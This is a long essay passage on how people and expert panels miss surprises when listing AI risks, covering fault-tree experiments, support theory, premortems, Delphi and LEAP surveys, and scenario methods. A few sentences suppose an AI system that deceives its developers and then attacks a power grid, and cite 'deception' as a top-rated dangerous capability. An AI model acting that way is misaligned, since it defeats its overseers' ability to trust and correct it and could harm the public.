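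The experiment compared groups of students with each other, so the researchers did not need to know why cars really fail to start. Even if the students who saw the full diagram were wrong about batteries, the other groups should have been wrong in the same way. A second experiment repeated the result and also found that people who saw a diagram with missing branches thought it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. Readers of a short list of AI dangers may likewise underestimate the total danger as well as the part that the list leaves out.

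Professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did the same task. Thirteen saw the full diagram and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have given 44.1% to "all other problems", but it gave 21.5%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, since they moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved 16%. With such small groups, some of this difference could be chance, but Chezy Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar result. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

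Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect:

- *Availability.* People do not think of causes that the diagram does not show them.
- *Ambiguity.* People are unsure where a cause belongs. For example, someone who thinks of a corroded cable may count it under the battery when the researchers meant it to go elsewhere.
- *Credibility.* People trust that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes.

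To separate the possible explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, had people come up with causes themselves, and had them sort causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity sometimes added to the threat.

Credibility would be the explanation most favorable to the participants, because it would make their answers partly reasonable. Someone who reads ten AI risks chosen by well-known experts may sensibly infer that the experts kept the most important ones. But that inference depends on how well the experts searched, and it fails if they stopped at ten because the magazine only had room for ten.

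### Support theory

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more importance when it appeared as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation, which is that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description A has a "support" s(A), a number that represents how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is then

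P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The theory adds a rule about detail. If A consists of two parts that cannot both be true, A₁ and A₂, then naming the parts gives at least as much support as the general description:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Unpacking means replacing a general description with its named parts. Suppose an analyst judges whether a company's next AI failure will come from misuse or from a technical fault. If "misuse" has a support of 4 and "technical fault" has 6, she gives misuse 4/10, or 40%. A colleague's version of the question spells out misuse as fraud, a cyberattack, fake images or some other misuse. Their supports of 2, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 6, so he gives misuse 6/12, or 50%. If the question had instead spelled out technical faults, and this had doubled their support to 12, misuse would have fallen to 4/16, or 25%. The wording alone can therefore move the answer from 25%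 to 50%, with no new evidence. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking moves judged probability in both directions in this way.

The formula fits the car experiment surprisingly well. If the shares on the full diagram are used as the supports, the battery has 26.4, fuel 19.3 and other engine problems 7.6. When the remaining branches were missing, participants gave "all other problems" 14%, which implies a support of about 8.7. Its support was 7.8 on the full diagram and should have risen to 46.8, so participants behaved as if the missing causes hardly existed. With 8.7, the formula gives 43% for the battery, 31% for fuel and 12% for the engine, almost exactly what participants gave. The fit is rougher for the diagram without battery, fuel and engine problems, where the formula gives 29% for the ignition system and participants gave 34%.

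This is likely to cause two errors in lists of possible surprises. An event will seem more probable when a contributor describes it in detail than when it is described in general terms, and the catch-all, which is the most general description, will be given too little probability. A compiler can partly correct the second error by spelling out the catch-all as, for example, "a new kind of accident, a new kind of crime or a new kind of law", but only with categories the compiler already has.

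Tversky and Koehler also found that the probabilities people give to two alternatives add up to 100%, while those for more than two usually do not. Suppose people judge three explanations of an event separately, each against "anything else". If each explanation has a support of 2 and "anything else" always has a support of 3, each explanation gets 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, and the total is 120%.

Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are contradictory only when the events exclude each other. Most lists of surprises contain events that could all happen in the same year, such as a cyberattack and a stock market crash, so a high total does not show an error. Compilers can instead check that the chance of at least one listed event happening does not exceed the sum of the separate chances. If a panel gives "some major AI surprise from this list" a 60% chance but its ten items add up to 35%, its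 estimates are inconsistent.

Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgments of probability more than judgments of frequency. The students with the car were judging frequency, because they estimated how many of 100 delays each problem caused, and they still made large errors. Forecasters who judge the probability of a single unprecedented event may well do worse.

### Scenarios that add up to more than one

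Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes similar experiments in which political experts judged broad outcomes and then worked through more detailed scenarios for how each might come about. One experiment was about the future of Canada, at a time when Quebec might have seceded. After the experts had worked through the scenarios, their probabilities for the outcomes could add up to more than one, even though only one of the outcomes could happen.

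The experts most prone to this were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory. Elsewhere in the book, foxes are the better forecasters. Their willingness to imagine how things could turn out differently usually helped them, but when a researcher supplied many scenarios, they found too many of them plausible. Organisers of a panel on surprises would probably want to invite foxes, but should be most careful with the probabilities foxes give.

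An organiser can rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%, but the result can still depend on how many scenarios were written for each outcome. Suppose an expert gives 25% to each of five scenarios, four in which a country breaks up and one in which it stays together. The total is 125%, and dividing by it gives each scenario 20%. The forecast chance of a breakup is then 80%, largely because four of the five scenarios describe one.

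Public discussion may have a similar effect. Slovic and colleagues argue that talking about an unlikely danger can make it easier to remember and imagine, and so make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Leading researchers raised the remote possibility that new organisms might escape and cause contamination. The public at first praised them as responsible, but the debate became heated, the more frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and the researchers soon regretted having mentioned the risks.

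### Dramatic events and million-to-one chances

Slovic and colleagues also describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans die each year from various causes. The researchers told them that motor accidents killed about 50,000 and asked about 40 other causes. The participants knew roughly which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated the rare ones. They put botulism, a kind of food poisoning, at 183 deaths a year, when it killed about two people. They also underestimated diabetes, which killed almost 39,000, at 1,476.

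Events on lists of surprises tend to resemble botulism more than diabetes, because they are rare and make good stories. Newspapers may contribute to people's errors in judging how common different causes of death are. Disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but two American local papers published about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. The number of deaths the papers reported from each cause correlated at about 0.7 with people's estimates of deaths from that cause. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that people's interests may also shape what newspapers print.

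People make the opposite mistake with possibilities they have ruled out. In a follow-up, participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right 81% of the time. When they gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 90% of the time, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. In another experiment, a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds beforehand helped somewhat, but participants who gave odds of 50 to 1 or more were still right only 83% of the time.

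The researchers then checked whether people meant these odds by offering them a game. It covered every answer to which a participant had given odds of at least 50 to 1. The participant would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. For each answer, the researcher would also draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and two red ones, and pay the participant a dollar if it was red. The game favoured anyone whose odds were accurate. Most participants were eager to play and lost a good deal of money, which the researchers gave back afterwards.

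The results support the warning by Ord and colleagues that a tiny probability is often less reliable than the reasoning behind it makes it look. They do not show that an event somebody calls a million-to-one chance really has a 10% chance, because these participants were choosing between two answers, where mistakes are common, while most conceivable disasters have never happened. A compiler should have a better reason than feeling sure before dropping an item as practically impossible.

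Experts make these errors too. Slovic and colleagues mention seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges did.

### Judging one's own list

In the car experiment the researchers supplied the diagram, but a contributor to a panel has to come up with the items. Charles Gettys, a psychologist at the University of Oklahoma, and his colleagues studied how people make such lists themselves in the late 1970s and the 1980s. In one task, participants learned which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. They then judged how likely their list was to contain the right one. People tended to leave out plausible answers and to think their lists were more complete than they were. Thomas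 Mehle, who worked with Gettys, found the same overconfidence when mechanics and novices listed possible causes of car trouble.

This kind of task is useful because it has a correct answer. To take an invented example, suppose a participant lists biology and chemistry as a student's possible majors and is 85% sure that one of them is right. If university records show that only 55% of students with those courses majored in either subject, she has overestimated the completeness of her list by 30 percentage points. People probably make such errors because they treat the difficulty of thinking of another answer as a sign that few are left. Someone listing possible AI surprises could make the same mistake after running out of ideas.

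In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) tested asking people what they did not know as a possible remedy. In their first study, 134 students at the University of Colorado answered two-choice quiz questions and said how confident they were. On three of the questions, they also wrote down the reasons for their confidence and later rated how much each reason concerned something unknown. On average, they were 67.4% confident and 62.2% correct, which made them overconfident by about five percentage points. Students whose reasons had more to do with unknowns were less overconfident. This is only a correlation. Walters and colleagues point out that people who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention what they did not know.

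In the second study, 254 participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered eight questions with four possible answers each. One group only answered the questions. Another also wrote down two pieces of missing information that would help, such as "I don't know what a CX-5 is" in a question about cars. A third group used an older technique called "consider the alternative" and wrote down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right.

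| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |

Listing unknowns made people less confident, while looking for reasons against their answer made them right more often. Both groups were less overconfident than the group without instructions, although the difference was not quite statistically significant for the second group.

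A third study tested 250 people on randomly chosen questions. Considering the unknowns cut overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while considering the alternative cut it only from 4.5 to 3.4. Considering the unknowns worked mainly on topics where people had been overconfident, reducing their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. On other topics, confidence barely changed. Such a selective effect would make the technique much more useful than a general instruction to be humble, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the two kinds of topic fell just short of statistical significance. The difference between the two techniques was further from significance and could easily be due to chance. Everyone also answered ten questions without instructions before answering ten with them, so practice or fatigue may account for part of the change.

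These studies are less relevant to lists of surprises than their subject suggests. Every quiz question included the right answer among its options. Participants lacked evidence about those options, but they never had to suspect that one was missing.

Walters and colleagues acknowledge another limit by distinguishing "retrievable" unknowns, which a person would recognise if prompted, from "unretrievable" ones, which somebody would first have to explain. An analyst judging whether a country has nuclear weapons may forget to ask whether it has enriched uranium, and a prompt to consider the unknowns can remind her. Even repeated prompts will not help someone who has never heard of enriched uranium. Fritz and Lederman draw a similar distinction between inattention and a missing concept. The prompt is still probably worth including in any forecasting exercise.

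Walters and colleagues also review evidence that people who know little about a set of outcomes tend to give them roughly equal probabilities. The diagrams with missing branches had four categories instead of seven, which raises an equal share from 14% to 25%. Even the small rise in "all other problems" may therefore come partly from people dividing the total more evenly, and not from noticing that anything was missing. On a list of ten surprises and a catch-all, the same habit would pull the catch-all towards 9%, however complete the list was.

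### Imagining that the failure has already happened

Another technique is the premortem, in which a project team imagines that its plan has already failed badly and each member writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein made the method popular with business readers. The organisers of an AI panel could similarly ask contributors to imagine that it is the end of next year and an AI event has overturned everyone's plans, and then to explain what the event was.

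In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and writes that imagining an event as having already occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *The premortem*, a page on Jason Collins's blog, corrects this claim. Mitchell and her colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might, but they did not check how good the reasons were.

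The word "correctly" makes a large difference, because a list of reasons can grow by 30% without identifying any more real dangers. Suppose a team writes ten reasons for failure, four of which are real dangers, and then adds three more. If two of the new reasons are real, the team has found six real dangers instead of four. If none are, it has only added three false alarms to investigate.

Later trials measured other things, such as confidence in a plan. According to *The premortem*, Beth Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed (a premortem) lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Whether either change was an improvement depends on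 how good the plan was.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad result and explained it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told which kind, or were not asked to imagine a result. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. A panel member who blames every imagined AI disaster on outside forces might produce a long list that gives the people responsible nothing to do.

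The most relevant trial compared people's lists of risks with problems that had arisen in a real project. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose work *The premortem* also summarises, randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a proximity fuse, which goes off near a target, to a torpedo that had previously had only a contact fuse. The plan came from a real project in which people had failed to foresee some serious problems. Senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it, and noted which risks matched the problems in the real project. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both measures and were better at finding the unforeseen problems.

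This is good evidence that the method can improve accuracy, but it is limited because the 101 people formed at most 25 teams of that size, all working on the same case. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the technique, describes black swans as unprecedented, hard to predict and potentially catastrophic. The people on the real project had not foreseen the torpedo's problems, but engineers who had never worked on it could think of them in 45 minutes, so the problems were foreseeable and one group had overlooked them.

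Trials with real tasks also look fairly promising. In *Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017), 52 army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure, using a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military method for the rest. In *Premortem light*, teams alternated in the same way between a short premortem and their usual method. With the short premortem they planned better, got stuck less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall. EFCOG, an association of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique very effective at revealing risks. It is hard to tell from such a review how much the teams would have found by another method.

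None of these trials shows that a premortem improves probability estimates. Support theory suggests that it could make them worse, because participants describe particular failures in detail and pretend that those failures are certain. An organiser could avoid some of this by collecting the items in a premortem and later asking different people to estimate how likely each item is.

### Longer lists from language models

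A language model can produce far more items than a panel, but the number of items is again a poor measure of how much a list covers. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 short research ideas on a single topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. After the first few hundred ideas, the rest may therefore be mostly repetition. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the exact share is out of date, and the study tested research ideas rather than lists of surprising events.

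A fair test for surprises would be to ask a model and a panel the same question and later count the important events that only one of them had named. The events would have to occur after the model's training, because a model that appears to predict earlier surprises may have been trained on reports of them. Gallop and Bischoff could choose engineers who did not know how the torpedo project had turned out, but it is difficult to remove such knowledge from a model.

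### Known answers and open futures

All these experiments needed a standard for judging the participants. The psychologists who removed branches from a diagram, for example, could compare participants' answers with the full diagram. Nobody has a full diagram in advance of what AI might do in the next ten years, so nobody can say how much a particular list has left out or how much weight its catch-all should have had.

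The experiments make it likely that people's catch-alls are too small, but they do not show by how much, so they do not justify a fixed correction such as tripling every catch-all. The correction needed varied even for one car. The students should have multiplied their figure for "all other problems" by 3.3 when the starting, ignition and mischief branches were missing, and by 2.7 when the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing. The mechanics should have multiplied theirs by about two.

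The missing causes were also easy to recognise. Every student had heard of ignition trouble, and most causes of car trouble had been familiar for decades. A surprise in AI may depend on a system or a use that does not exist yet. People who overlook familiar causes are unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones, but they might make a different mistake. Someone who has read many stories about uncontrollable machines could assign too high a probability to unknown causes, and a task about cars would not reveal this.

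Researchers could make these experiments more realistic by using records of past AI incidents. They could show forecasters a catalogue of incidents up to the end of one year, ask what share of the next year's incidents would be of a kind not in the catalogue, and compare the answers with what happened and with a Good–Turing estimate. This would test judgments about ordinary incidents reasonably well, but it would be much less informative about disasters, since most years would contain none.

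## What expert panels produce when asked for surprises

Premortems help small teams think of more ways a plan could fail, but the organisers of a large panel may receive hundreds of answers. They have to merge, rank and shorten these, and can easily lose an idea that only one expert had.

### Imaginable and true surprises

In the 1990s, climate researchers discussed what organisers can sensibly ask such a panel for. In *Environmental Surprise* (1996), Robert Kates and William Clark considered how people might expect the unexpected. Two years later, Stephen Schneider, Billie Turner and Holly Morehouse Garriga addressed the apparent contradiction in that aim. Strictly, a surprise is an event that nobody expected. They defined an "imaginable surprise" more loosely, as an event or process that departs from the expectations of some definable community, even if a few people expected it.

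A collapse of the Atlantic currents that keep northern Europe mild would be an imaginable surprise. Oceanographers described the possibility in the 1980s, but most people who thought about climate change expected gradual warming. The ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985, came closer to a true surprise. Chemists had warned since 1974 that certain industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, but they didn't foresee the hole because their models left out the reactions on polar clouds that destroy much of the ozone over Antarctica each spring.

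Schneider and his colleagues added that people can sometimes recognise the conditions for a surprise without being able to imagine the surprise. For example, a complex system is more likely to behave unexpectedly when something is changing it quickly. A panel on AI could therefore ask where companies are giving AI systems new permissions fastest. Experts can answer that question even if they have no idea what will go wrong.

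### What happens to an answer that only one expert gives

The simplest way to collect imaginable surprises is to ask people an open-ended question, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has done on a large scale. The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Tetlock, started the panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it regularly until 2028. At its launch LEAP had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can see who changes their mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a partial remedy for the weaknesses of expert surveys, which include biased selection and anchoring (the pull of a number or example that people have just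 seen).

LEAP's early waves included free-text questions, one of which asked panellists to list the cognitive limitations of AI. The Institute's staff compiled the most common answers and used them to write a forecasting question for the next wave. A limitation that only one expert had named would not have been included, however important it was.

Keeping only the most common answers removes much of the benefit of a large panel. Suppose 1% of the experts in a field know of some obscure danger. A panel of 15 experts chosen at random has a 14% chance of including at least one of them, while a panel of 300 has a 95% chance. The larger panel will probably hear about the danger, but from only about three people, which is too few to put it among the most common answers.

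The filter is reasonable, though, because every forecasting question takes up panellists' time, and many lone answers are probably mistakes or odd wordings of a common idea. LEAP also asks panellists to explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. A lone idea may survive there, but someone would have to read the explanations to find it.

With little extra work, organisers could keep more of the ideas that only one expert names. If 300 experts give three answers each, and 45 of the 900 answers name something nobody else named, the Good–Turing estimate gives a 5% chance that the next answer would also be new. Publishing the 45 answers would let other researchers check them. The organisers could also choose five of them at random and ask the whole panel about them in the next wave.

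### Pooling lists that already exist

Researchers can also combine published lists, as Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) did for AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. They began with a search that returned 17,288 records and have since added documents that experts recommended. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents. Many entries describe the same risk in different words, so the number of distinct risks is much smaller. Entries can also use the same word for different risks. For example, "privacy" can mean that a model leaks its training data or that a government spies on its citizens.

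The separate lists leave out many risks. Of the 74 lists, only about five (7%) mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and only about two (3%) mention the welfare of AI systems themselves. Someone who read ten of the lists, chosen at random, would have a 47% chance of finding nothing on interacting systems and a 75% chance of finding nothing on AI welfare. A company that checks its plans against one well-known list could therefore miss a risk that other researchers described years ago.

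Pooling the documents gives a rarely mentioned risk its own category, next to the risks that nearly everybody mentions, but it cannot supply a risk that none of the 74 documents contains. Slattery and colleagues assigned 87% of the entries to a type of harm and left some unsorted because the descriptions were too vague. These vague entries may include a few early descriptions of something new, since people often describe an unfamiliar danger badly at first.

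### Rating risks in anonymous rounds

Once organisers have a list, they can ask experts to rate it using the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, which makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. They then read a summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and revise their own. The organisers repeat this process for two or more rounds.

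In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Westerman and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The risks correspond to the categories in the repository. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons development, ranked highest, at 21.5% if companies and other organisations stay on their current course. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk management frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable".

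These figures can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the categories overlap. An AI system that deceives its developers and then attacks a power grid could count under several of them. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but overlap makes that total too high. Judging 24 named risks separately probably inflates the total as well, as support theory predicts.

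*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study from the MIT AI Risk Repository, was not designed to find surprises, since the researchers supplied the 24 risks. In the comments it quotes, experts mostly explain why familiar problems such as cyberattacks and inequality will persist. Other Delphi organisers start with an open question and let the panel rate the answers in later rounds. An idea raised by only one expert fares much better this way than under LEAP's filter, because the whole panel sees it.

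A surprising idea can still lose influence in later rounds. Suppose nine experts give an accident a 2% chance, and a tenth gives it 40% because she knows that most hospitals buy their software from the same supplier. If the others read her reason, they may raise their estimates. If they see only the numbers, she may think she made a mistake and lower her estimate to 10%. The panel's estimates would then be closer together, but only because it had lost its best information. Organisers can limit this by circulating the reasons as well as the numbers, and by publishing the range of answers from every round.

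### Wild cards and weak signals

In a typical wild-card workshop, participants first describe the future they expect or the plan they want to test. They then write unlikely but important events on cards, or receive cards prepared by the organisers. Small groups each take a card, assume the event has happened, and work out who would be affected and what those people would do. Finally, they decide what to change in the plan. Nobody has to agree that the event is likely, so a participant can suggest something odd without defending it.

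The surprises a panel produces depend heavily on who is on it. The UK Government's *Futures Toolkit* advises organisers to involve as diverse a group as possible and to consider how to represent the people their work will affect. A nurse may think of an AI accident that a computer scientist would not, because she knows what staff do when the computers are down.

Some organisers now use language models to provide the starting material. Chatham House's *Putting the fizz into transformative futures* describes a method that begins with "weak signals", such as the behaviour of people at the edges of society who see it differently from the majority. One language model searches for these signals. Another writes fragments of a future in which they have become normal, leaving them unfinished so that participants have something to discuss. This may get a group away from the trends everybody already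 talks about. Whether it leads to better warnings is unknown and would be hard to test, because a workshop usually ends with a discussion rather than checkable, dated predictions.

### Combining factors systematically

Another way to reach unfamiliar cases is to combine familiar factors mechanically and look at every result. Foresight researchers call this morphological analysis. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used it to write scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The Centre for Future Generations describes the steps in some detail:

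1. The researchers listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI.
2. They kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. These included whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, and whether there is a binding international safety agreement.
3. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question and formed every combination of answers, which gives 2⁹, or 512.
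4. They discarded combinations that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy.
5. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which they revised after consulting 20 outside experts.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. It arranges them mainly by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many lead it. In one ending, a handful of companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. The Centre considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility on its own merits.

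For the fourth step, the Centre describes four rules that by themselves reduce the 512 combinations to 210. One rule removes worlds in which the US and China race for strategic dominance although AI cannot yet speed up AI research. The researchers thought such a race unrealistic, but that is a forecast and could be wrong. Another rule removes worlds in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The Centre says it left these out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. A reader of the scenarios could therefore be surprised by a good outcome that the researchers had considered plausible.

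A third rule seems to have removed more than the researchers intended. It discards worlds without an international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These two conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both are literally true if a Chinese developer leads by a year, so the rule discards that world too.

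The researchers had already set aside some of the more surprising factors in the second step. Their original list included a public backlash in which over 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress, and at least half of Americans perceiving AI systems as conscious. They dropped both because they would mainly matter by changing the likelihood of other factors, such as a treaty. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, since 25 yes-or-no factors would give more than 33 million. But a government that has prepared for a treaty may still be unprepared for the public anger that might lead to one.

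The outside experts added at least one possibility that the combinations had not produced. The researchers had assumed that a US-China arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts suggested that it might settle into a long stand-off. The Centre wrote an ending for each. The UK's Government Office for Science also starts from combinations and relies on judgment to choose among them. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties into five narratives. The combinations are most useful as a checklist that makes researchers explain why they have left a case out.

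### LEAP's forecasts of a major AI harm event

In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked panellists about harm from AI without requiring them to say beforehand how it would happen. The main question was whether AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median probability of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

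The panel also forecast when such an event would happen if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These products are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. All these routes are familiar, and most appear in the repository in some form. The 62% is more useful than the ranking for thinking about surprises, because the event is defined by the amount of harm, not its cause. If AI kills 60 people in a way that no panellist imagined, it still counts.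 The question is therefore a catch-all with a fairly clear resolution criterion, although people may disagree about whether AI caused the deaths.

Taleb's objection about size applies fully to this question, because either a single crash of an AI-controlled airliner or a war could meet the definition. The two thresholds are also far apart. US agencies usually value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so preventing 50 deaths is valued at well under $1 billion, less than a hundredth of the financial threshold.

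Other questions in the wave accounted better for the size of an event. One asked how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1% and 10% if it is rapid. Another asked for the dollar amount of cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI in 2031. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects $70 billion, and experts see a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more.

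A precise question can also exclude a closely related event. In this wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

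LEAP's answers are hard to reconcile with those of the Delphi panel. LEAP's experts implied about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% by 2030 to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths. Any event that kills a million people also kills at least 50, so the Delphi figure should be the lower of the two. But the Delphi definition also counted intangible damage, and the Delphi researchers reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians. The two surveys also asked different experts. Even so, they give very different impressions of what experts believe.

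### Asking which events would change experts' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for events worth watching by interviewing 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, for about an hour each (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The interviewer first asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The interviewee then named events that would noticeably change that probability, usually at three dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The interviewee had to consider each event at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. The Institute promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

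The researchers turned these events into 75 precise forecasting questions. One was whether AI systems would shut a large number of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other essential parts of life by 2030. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. From these estimates the researchers calculated each question's value of information, meaning the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that learning the answer would remove on average.

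Thirteen of the questions from the interviews were compared with ten of the most popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

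| Question | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of essential parts of life | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning grows very fast | 1.68% |
| Best of the popular questions (researchers succeed in aligning superintelligent AI) | 0.28% |

The comparison favours the interviews somewhat. McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the 13 questions after a quick round of ratings that included the same superforecasters, but chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. Users of those sites often pick questions because the events themselves matter, not because they would reveal anything about extinction. The scores also depend on only seven or eight people, and a single strong opinion put the top question where it is. Nobody will know until at least 2030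 whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they expect to.

More usefully for people who shorten lists, the study suggests that a quick filter can discard good entries, though two cases are weak evidence. Forecasters spent about a minute on each question in the quick round, which eliminated the question about a million deaths. The researchers later added it back, and it finished first. They had also included a question about AI systems making purchases by themselves, chosen at random from the lower-rated half of the list. It came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

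People can also interpret the same event differently. One question was whether the world would still lack a safe, human-level AI system by 2070. If so, the experts, who were already worried about AI, would raise their probability of extinction by half on average. The more sceptical superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, perhaps because they would take it to mean that nobody had built human-level AI at all. Listing the event only as "important" would leave out this disagreement.

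Conditional trees are better at finding informative events than rare ones, because interviewees had to leave out anything they thought less than 10% likely. But an event that seems fairly likely to one person may surprise another. For example, the superforecasters gave the accident with a million deaths only a 6% chance. The interviews also produced ideas that the websites lacked. A member of the research team compared 31 of the experts' ideas about AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) with the existing questions and judged that 17 were mostly or wholly missing. That number is only a rough indication, because the team member was the only rater and may not have been impartial.

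### How wording changes the answers

Another problem with asking panels for the probabilities of rare events is that the answers can depend heavily on how the question is presented. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, describes an experiment the Institute published in 2023. When people gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it as a chance of 1 in some number, next to examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

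It isn't clear that either answer reflects what people believed. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because these look like small percentages. The same person may write 1 in 10 million after reading about lightning, because the examples make such numbers seem normal. Most events on lists of surprises have low probabilities, so they are especially prone to this effect. A change of format could not produce an error this large for an event with a probability near 50%.

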